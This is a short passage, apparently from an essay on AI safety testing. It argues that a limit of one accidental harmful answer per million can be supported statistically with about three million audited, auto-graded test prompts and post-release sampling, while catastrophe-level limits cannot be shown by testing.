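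The objection is strong for catastrophes but weak for ordinary accidents. Supporting a limit of one accidental harmful answer in a million at 95% confidence would take 3.0 million test prompts without a failure. This is feasible with automatic grading, provided that people audit the grader. ChatGPT receives that many messages in under two minutes, so a developer could keep checking the limit after release by grading a random sample of real messages. A limit on catastrophes could still guide design, as 10⁻⁹ does for aircraft, but no feasible number of test prompts would show that a model meets it.
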